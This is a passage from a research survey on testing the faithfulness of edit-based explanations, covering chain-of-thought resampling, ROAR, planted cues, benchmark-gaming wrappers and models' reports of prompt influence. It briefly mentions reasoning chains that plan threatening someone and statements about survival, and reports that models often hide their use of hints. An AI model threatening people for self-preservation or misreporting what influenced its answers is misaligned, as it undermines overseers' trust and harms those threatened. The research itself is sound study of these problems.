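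The second measure is subject to selection bias, because the investigator doesn't choose which continuations leave an idea out. Perhaps the model misread the problem in those ten cases, and the misreading caused both the missing sentence and the wrong answers. The bias is worse for plans, because a chain that never again mentions threatening someone will rarely end in a threat. A high score for the sentence that plans the threat is therefore partly a product of the method. The low scores for statements about survival are more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee them. Inserting such statements also had almost no effect.

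Even this measure covers only one idea at a time, and an influence can be spread across the whole chain. Macar and colleagues therefore edited the prompt and kept the reasoning unchanged. They took 40 questions on which a hint made a wrong answer more likely, and for each one a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the first sentence of the chain to a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually as they included more sentences, so removing any single sentence would probably have missed most of the hint's effect.

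### The case for simply removing steps

Nikankin and colleagues prefer removing steps to replacing them. They argue that replacing many steps at once introduces uncontrolled differences, so an investigator can't attribute a change in the answer to the original steps. Substitution also requires a capable model to write consistent replacements.

The argument for removal is strong for their purpose. Their search tests subsets of chains that average between about 70 and 190 steps, and dozens of replacement sentences would each add content of their own, as "However, that's speculative" does. They also make the model answer immediately after the edited chain, so it cannot write a removed step down again, though it can still work the step out internally.

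But removal leaves gaps. If a chain defines w as the number of weeks and the search deletes the definition, the later equation 16w = 400 may confuse the model because w is now undefined, which is unrelated to how the model first used the definition. The attainability limit excludes the most surprising gaps, but deletion cannot show what the model would have thought instead. Macar and colleagues designed their method to answer that question.

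Nikankin and colleagues also compared kinds of edit. They changed one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it or averaging its internal activations over ten other chains. The outcomes were highly correlated, and in the vast majority of cases no edit had a meaningful effect on sufficiency. This agreement is weak evidence that the choice of edit hardly matters, because methods will agree when almost none of their edits has an effect. The model's activations after the edited step were more sensitive to the edits. Changes in these activations were also correlated across the edits, but deletion and filler generally caused larger changes than paraphrasing and averaging.

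The disagreement is limited, because removal and resampling suit different purposes. Removal suits finding which steps of a calculation are enough, especially when the model must answer immediately. Resampling is the better starting point for finding out whether a different thought would have changed an open-ended decision, provided that someone checks what else changed in the new sentences.

### Edits that have to pass gates

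Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, control substitutions with explicit rules. They study two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, which answer questions about scans and X-rays. GPT-4o-mini changes one detail of a model's reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and states which answer the edited reasoning implies. An edit should meet four criteria:

- the implied answer differs from the original answer;
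- exactly one clinical detail has changed;
- the edit is a genuine contradiction and not a rewording;
- the word overlap with the original is below 0.75.

The overlap is the number of distinct words that the two versions share, divided by the number that occur in either. GPT-4o-mini has three attempts to meet the criteria. If all fail, Bhowal and colleagues keep the attempt with the least overlap and record which criteria it missed. They exclude edits that don't imply a new answer, but their definition of the analysed set doesn't include the other three criteria.

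The overlap limit is meant to reject edits that change almost nothing, but it conflicts with the rule that only one detail may change. Replacing one word in a text of n distinct words with a new word gives an overlap of (n − 1) / (n + 1). For 11 distinct words this is 10/12, or 0.83, which is too high to pass. Only texts with six or fewer distinct words could pass with a one-word replacement, and the models' explanations average 10.7 and 29.5 words. The fallback then favours the attempt that reworded the most, although GPT-4o-mini is prompted to keep everything else identical.

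The average overlap was 0.759 for LLaVA-Med and 0.860 for MedGemma, both above the limit. Since no overlap can exceed 1, at least 44% of MedGemma's edits must have broken the rule. Yet with an average of 1.77 attempts, at most 39% of items can have used all three attempts. The two averages may cover different items, or the program may not have applied the limit as described. A better rule would drop the limit and check that every difference between the versions belongs to the one changed detail.

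Bhowal and colleagues also varied how the model received the edited reasoning. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the one the edited reasoning implied, on closed questions that were nearly all yes-or-no.

| Presentation of the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As the model's own preceding text | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "Evidence", with an instruction to rely only on it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
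| As "Evidence", without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

Telling LLaVA-Med that it wrote the text had the opposite effect from putting the text where its own reasoning would be. Position does not explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differ in other ways, such as whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning. Still, an investigator who can only paste edited reasoning into a prompt may greatly underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

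As a control, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the reasoning without changing any clinical facts. Replacing the model's own text with the paraphrase changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. Paraphrasing did more harm in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, where the models still had much of their reasoning left to generate. The medical models had to answer immediately, so there was no later reasoning that a more confident style could affect.

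The same difference may explain why these edits were so effective even though another model wrote them, while Macar and colleagues' off-policy sentences had little effect. The medical edits contradict a fact the answer depends on, and the model cannot reconsider afterwards. The off-policy sentences were often vague, and the model could write many more sentences after them. The effect of a reasoning edit on the answer therefore depends on how much the model can write afterwards, as well as on who wrote the edit.

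## How to test whether a constraint is a good one

A fluency limit, a protected frame or a set of gates is worth having only if it makes explanations more faithful. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no correct explanation of a large model's output to compare with. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but a constraint can do well on any of these for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

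### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", so that unfamiliar inputs would not distort the result.

1. Train a model and use the explanation method to rank the features of every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked features with an uninformative value. Do this for several shares of the features, from 10% to 90%.
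3. For each share, train five new models from scratch on the altered training data and average their accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Do the same with a random ranking.

A method passes if its ranking lowers accuracy more than a random ranking does. On three image datasets, integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, which ignores the model.

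ROAR mostly tests whether a ranking finds informative features in the data. In the earlier example, "superb" and an exclamation mark always occur together in the reviews, and the model uses only "superb". A correct explanation ranks "superb" first. ROAR removes the word, but the new models learn from the exclamation mark, so accuracy stays the same and the correct explanation fails the test. *GANMEX* (2020) also points out that ROAR scores a series of retrained models and so indicates which features matter in the dataset.

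A ranking can even improve its ROAR score by losing all information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with an example in which the input is two coin flips and the label equals the first. Half of the explanations correctly name the first coin as the one the model uses, and the other half correctly name the second. When ROAR removes the second coin, the label can still be read from the first. If an added step makes every explanation name the first coin, the explanations no longer depend on the model, but the score improves because ROAR now always removes the coin that determines the label.

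The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps, which cannot add information about the model, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, though often only slightly. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. On bird photographs missing a random half of their pixels, retrained models reached 71.0% accuracy, but only 28.2% when the missing half was a single rectangle. A rule that edits whole phrases might score better for the same reason, if a phrase carries more information than the same number of scattered words. Removing random phrases of equal length would be a suitable control.

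In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapt ROAR to text and address the problem of redundant words. If "great" is removed from "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a retrained model can still use "liked". They recompute the ranking after removing each tenth of the words, so that a faithful method can find "liked" next. This makes the test fairer to the method, but the later rankings explain the retrained models, not the deployed one. Across eight datasets and two kinds of network, no method was consistently best, so a constraint that passes on one model may fail on another.

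ROAR can show that a constraint helps a method find informative words, as it did when Pham and colleagues added infilling to LIME, but it cannot show that the original model used those words.

### Planting a cue

Another approach is to train a model that relies on a known cue. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) adds artificial tokens to real datasets. In the simplest version, the token "#0" always means label 0 and "#1" always means label 1. In the "context" version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the "order" version, both tokens are present and the first one determines the label.

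1. Copy some of the real examples, insert the cue at random positions and set the label to match. This makes the dataset 20% larger.
2. For the two-token cues, also insert single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a token alone is neither unusual nor informative.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on examples that all contain the cue. The first should be almost always right, and the second should be right half the time.
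5. Apply the explanation method to the first model and count how many of its top-ranked tokens belong to the cue.

Step 4 verifies that the model uses the cue, which is the main strength of the design. The BERT models scored at least 99.7% in this step, while the models without the planted data scored 50%. This table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue for BERT, averaged over three datasets.

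| Method | Single token | Context | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, unknown-word symbol | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME, mask symbol | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the mask | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The two LIME rows differ only in the replacement, so comparing them tests that choice directly. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word symbol did better because it, unlike the mask, appeared in the classifier's training on the task. That fits the argument for edits that resemble the training data. But nearly all of the difference in the "context" column comes from one dataset (0.88 against 0.62), and each result comes from a single trained model. Deletion did worse on average than either symbol.

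How well the gradient works also depends on the model. With an LSTM, an older kind of network, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token cues.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider the planted-cue test the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but object that a model may behave very differently on examples that contain such cues. The test shows only whether a method can detect a cue the investigator already knows about.

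Artificial tokens also make the test easy for fluent replacement. A language model would never predict "#0" from the context, so it always replaces the cue with something else. It would usually put back a real cue, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons". A fairer test of fluency would plant a cue that is predictable from its context. The test also doesn't cover the problem with "superb" and "moving", because none of the three cues is redundant. Planting two tokens that are each enough to determine the label would cover it.

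### Agreement with people

Overlap with human highlights is easy to measure wherever annotated data exist, and the evaluation of LIME-LLM depends on it. But a model may not use the same words people use. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of many of these answers would therefore not mark words in the question as essential, although any person would.

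A constraint can raise an explanation's agreement with human highlights by excluding the words the model relies on. Suppose a classifier gives "A superb and moving film. 9/10" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and relies almost entirely on the rating. Deleting "9/10" lowers the probability by 0.40, "superb" by 0.01 and "moving" by slightly less. People have highlighted "superb" and "moving". A method that selects the two highest-scoring words returns "9/10" and "superb", for an overlap (F1) of 0.5. If a constraint forbids edits to numbers in order to avoid odd text, the method returns "superb" and "moving", and the overlap rises to 1.0. But deleting the selected words now lowers the probability by only about 0.02, compared with about 0.41 without the constraint. Reporting this drop alongside the overlap would reveal the problem.

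An implausible explanation is just as hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model or in the method. Nauta and colleagues stress that one cannot tell which by looking at the explanation. They also found that one in three papers on explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence. Agreement is more useful when there is independent evidence that the model relies on the highlighted words, but then the highlights add little to that evidence.

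### When the test makes the same edit

Pham and colleagues found that deletion-based and replacement-based methods each do best when the test makes the same kind of edit they do. For example, a test that deletes only a method's top-ranked word scores the method by that word's leave-one-out importance. Leave-one-out ranks the word with the largest value first, so no other method can score higher on this test. If the test deletes several words, another method can score higher when some of the words are redundant, but leave-one-out usually keeps its advantage.

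Ju and colleagues used three tests to compare leave-one-out, Kim and colleagues' input marginalisation and HEDGE, which replaces words with the padding symbol. Higher scores are better on each test.

| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words using BERT | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

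Each method wins one test. HEDGE's win is harder to interpret because that test changes the kind of edit and also removes the unimportant words instead of the important ones. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests should not be used for quantitative comparisons. That seems too strict, because if one method wins under several kinds of edit, including some that none of the compared methods use, its advantage is at least not due to a test using the same edit as the method.

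### Scores that rise while the explanations stay the same

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues inflate comprehensiveness scores without improving any explanation. They wrap a classifier in a program with a detector that guesses whether a text is an original, only the highlighted words, or the text without those words. In the last two cases, the detector also guesses which label the classifier had predicted for the original.

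- If the text looks like an original, the classifier answers as usual.
- If it looks like highlighted words, the program gives the predicted label a confidence of 1.
- If it looks like a remainder, the program gives that label a confidence of 0.

For example, a classifier might be 0.7 confident in "positive" for a full review and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. Adding the wrapper lowers the second confidence to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7.

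| Highlights chosen by | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18, 0.89 | 0.28, 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | 0.26, 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | 0.31, 0.77 |
| Random choice | 0.01, 0.65 | 0.10, 0.75 |

On MultiRC, random highlights with the wrapper scored more than twice as high as LIME without it. The wrapped classifier was as accurate as before on the film reviews and almost as accurate on MultiRC.

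Two details slightly weaken the paper's account. The results for random highlights are identical to two decimal places for film reviews and BoolQ, which looks like a copying error, so the MultiRC figures are safer to rely on. The claim of dramatic gains also holds much better for comprehensiveness than for sufficiency. On film reviews, the average gain in sufficiency was 0.05, nearly all of it from the random highlights.

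Although no ordinary developer would build such a wrapper, the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on cut-up texts can be almost independent of its behaviour on whole ones. It is therefore risky to compare these scores between models or to train a model to maximise them. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks, because a benchmark has to remain meaningful when people optimise for it. The scores may still be useful for comparing explanations of one fixed model that nobody has tuned for the test.

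The detector was right 77.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the dataset and method, because cut-up texts are easy to recognise. To test a proposed constraint, an investigator could train a similar detector on edits that obey it. If the new detector cannot distinguish these edits from original texts, a wrapper of this kind would fail.

### Testing with fluent counterfactuals

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh developed their fluent edits for a protocol that scores explanation methods for autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it.

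1. Train a separate language model, the editor, to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Give the editor the label that the tested model considered second most likely, and let it fill the gaps.
4. If the tested model's prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An explanation is better if it needs less masking. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked for 200 film-review sentences, counting each failure as reaching the 50% limit.

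| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma | General Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Random ranking | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |

For the general model, the best method beat random choice by only four points, and on news articles no method consistently beat it. Integrated gradients may have done badly because the experiment used five steps along the path, compared with 25 in Hooker and colleagues' study and at least 100 in Bastings and colleagues'.

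For the general model, the three editors ranked the methods similarly, while deletion, masks and blocked attention gave quite different rankings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as support for their edits, but the support is modest because all three editors learned the task in the same way and could share the same faults.

The main weakness is that the editor receives the target label, as in MiCE. It can write a word like "dreadful" into any gap where it fits, so the test partly measures which gaps can hold such a word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may also exploit the tested model's shortcuts. A useful control would fill the same gaps without a target label and measure how far the tested model's confidence falls.

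### Are two edits comparable in size?

When two tests give different results, one of them may simply have made larger changes. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau rate each edit by how much it should matter to the answer:

- 0: the meaning stays the same, or the change doesn't affect the reasoning;
- 1: a small change that leaves the support for each answer option in place;
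- 2: a change that weakens or removes the support for an option;
- 3: a change that clearly shifts support to another listed option.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigns the ratings, which correlated at about 0.89 with a human annotator's on 96 edited questions and 96 edited chains of thought. Two common automatic measures, embedding distance and the change in predictability, had correlations between −0.28 and 0.07, so they are poor guides to whether an edit should change the answer.

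Le and colleagues then rated the edits in an existing collection of reasoning chains, each with one mistaken step. An earlier study had used these edits to test whether models rely on their reasoning. More than half of the edits had a strength of 0 or 1, so an unchanged answer was often the right response.

Edits with the same strength rating had different effects on questions and reasoning. On a set of science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer after 84% of strength-3 edits to the question, but only 29% of strength-3 edits to the reasoning, possibly because the other reasoning steps still supported the original answer. Strength-0 edits to questions also often changed more than 20% of answers. Le and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only within one type of edit. Strong reasoning edits were rare, so the percentages for them are uncertain.

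The scale measures what should change a careful reader's answer, so it is a poor filter for finding a model's faults. A strength-0 edit that changes the model's answer may be the most revealing edit in the set. Reporting results for each strength is therefore better than discarding the weak edits.

### Influence defined by one specified change

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by specifying the exact change. The study tests whether models correctly report that their answers depended on something in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. Each piece of information points to a known answer. The researchers sample one answer with the information in the prompt, then four more with the information removed.

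- The information is influential if the first answer matches the one it points to and at most one of the other four does.
- It is non-influential if the first answer doesn't match, or if at least three of the four do.
- If the first answer matches and exactly two of the four do, the case is not scored.

The unit is self-contained, so deleting it leaves an ordinary question and avoids most fluency problems. Zhou and colleagues also state that a model may still rely internally on text labeled "non-influential", as the sentence about Houston in Beyoncé's biography illustrated.

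By this definition, nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential user suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also credited 65% of the non-influential ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from the removal test raised its accuracy, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, from 49% to 86%, where 50% is chance.

The thresholds have a weakness, because the researchers sample only one answer with the information present. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" 25% of the time whether or not the user suggests it. When it does answer "Lyon", the rule will label the suggestion influential with a probability of

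0.75⁴ + 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.74

although the suggestion has no effect. Sampling several answers with the suggestion too would fix this. The problem is probably smaller in practice, since models tend to answer short factual questions consistently. Annotators who checked 100 of the trained model's apparent errors questioned only eight of the influence labels.

### What a report should state

Because the definition is explicit, a reader can find this weakness with a short calculation. Most edit-based explanations come with less detail. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that studies should report them along with the scores. For edits to text, a report should answer at least these questions:

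1. What unit did the method edit (words, phrases, sentences, reasoning steps or concepts), and which parts of the input did it protect?
2. What replaced the removed text? If a language model wrote the replacement, did it know which answer to aim for?
3. Which filters and thresholds did an edit have to pass, and how many times did the investigator sample the output?
4. What share of the proposed edits did the filters reject, and which kinds? A fluency filter may reject nearly every replacement for "hot" in "hot air balloons", and the word will then seem unimportant because the method hardly tested it.
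5. Do the conclusions survive another reasonable set of edits?

The last question matters most, because explanations often disagree. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An investigator can use a second set of edits to find out how much they can safely claim. With "The film was not bad", deletion and masking agreed that the phrase "not bad" was important but disagreed about which word mattered more, so a report should claim only that the phrase mattered.
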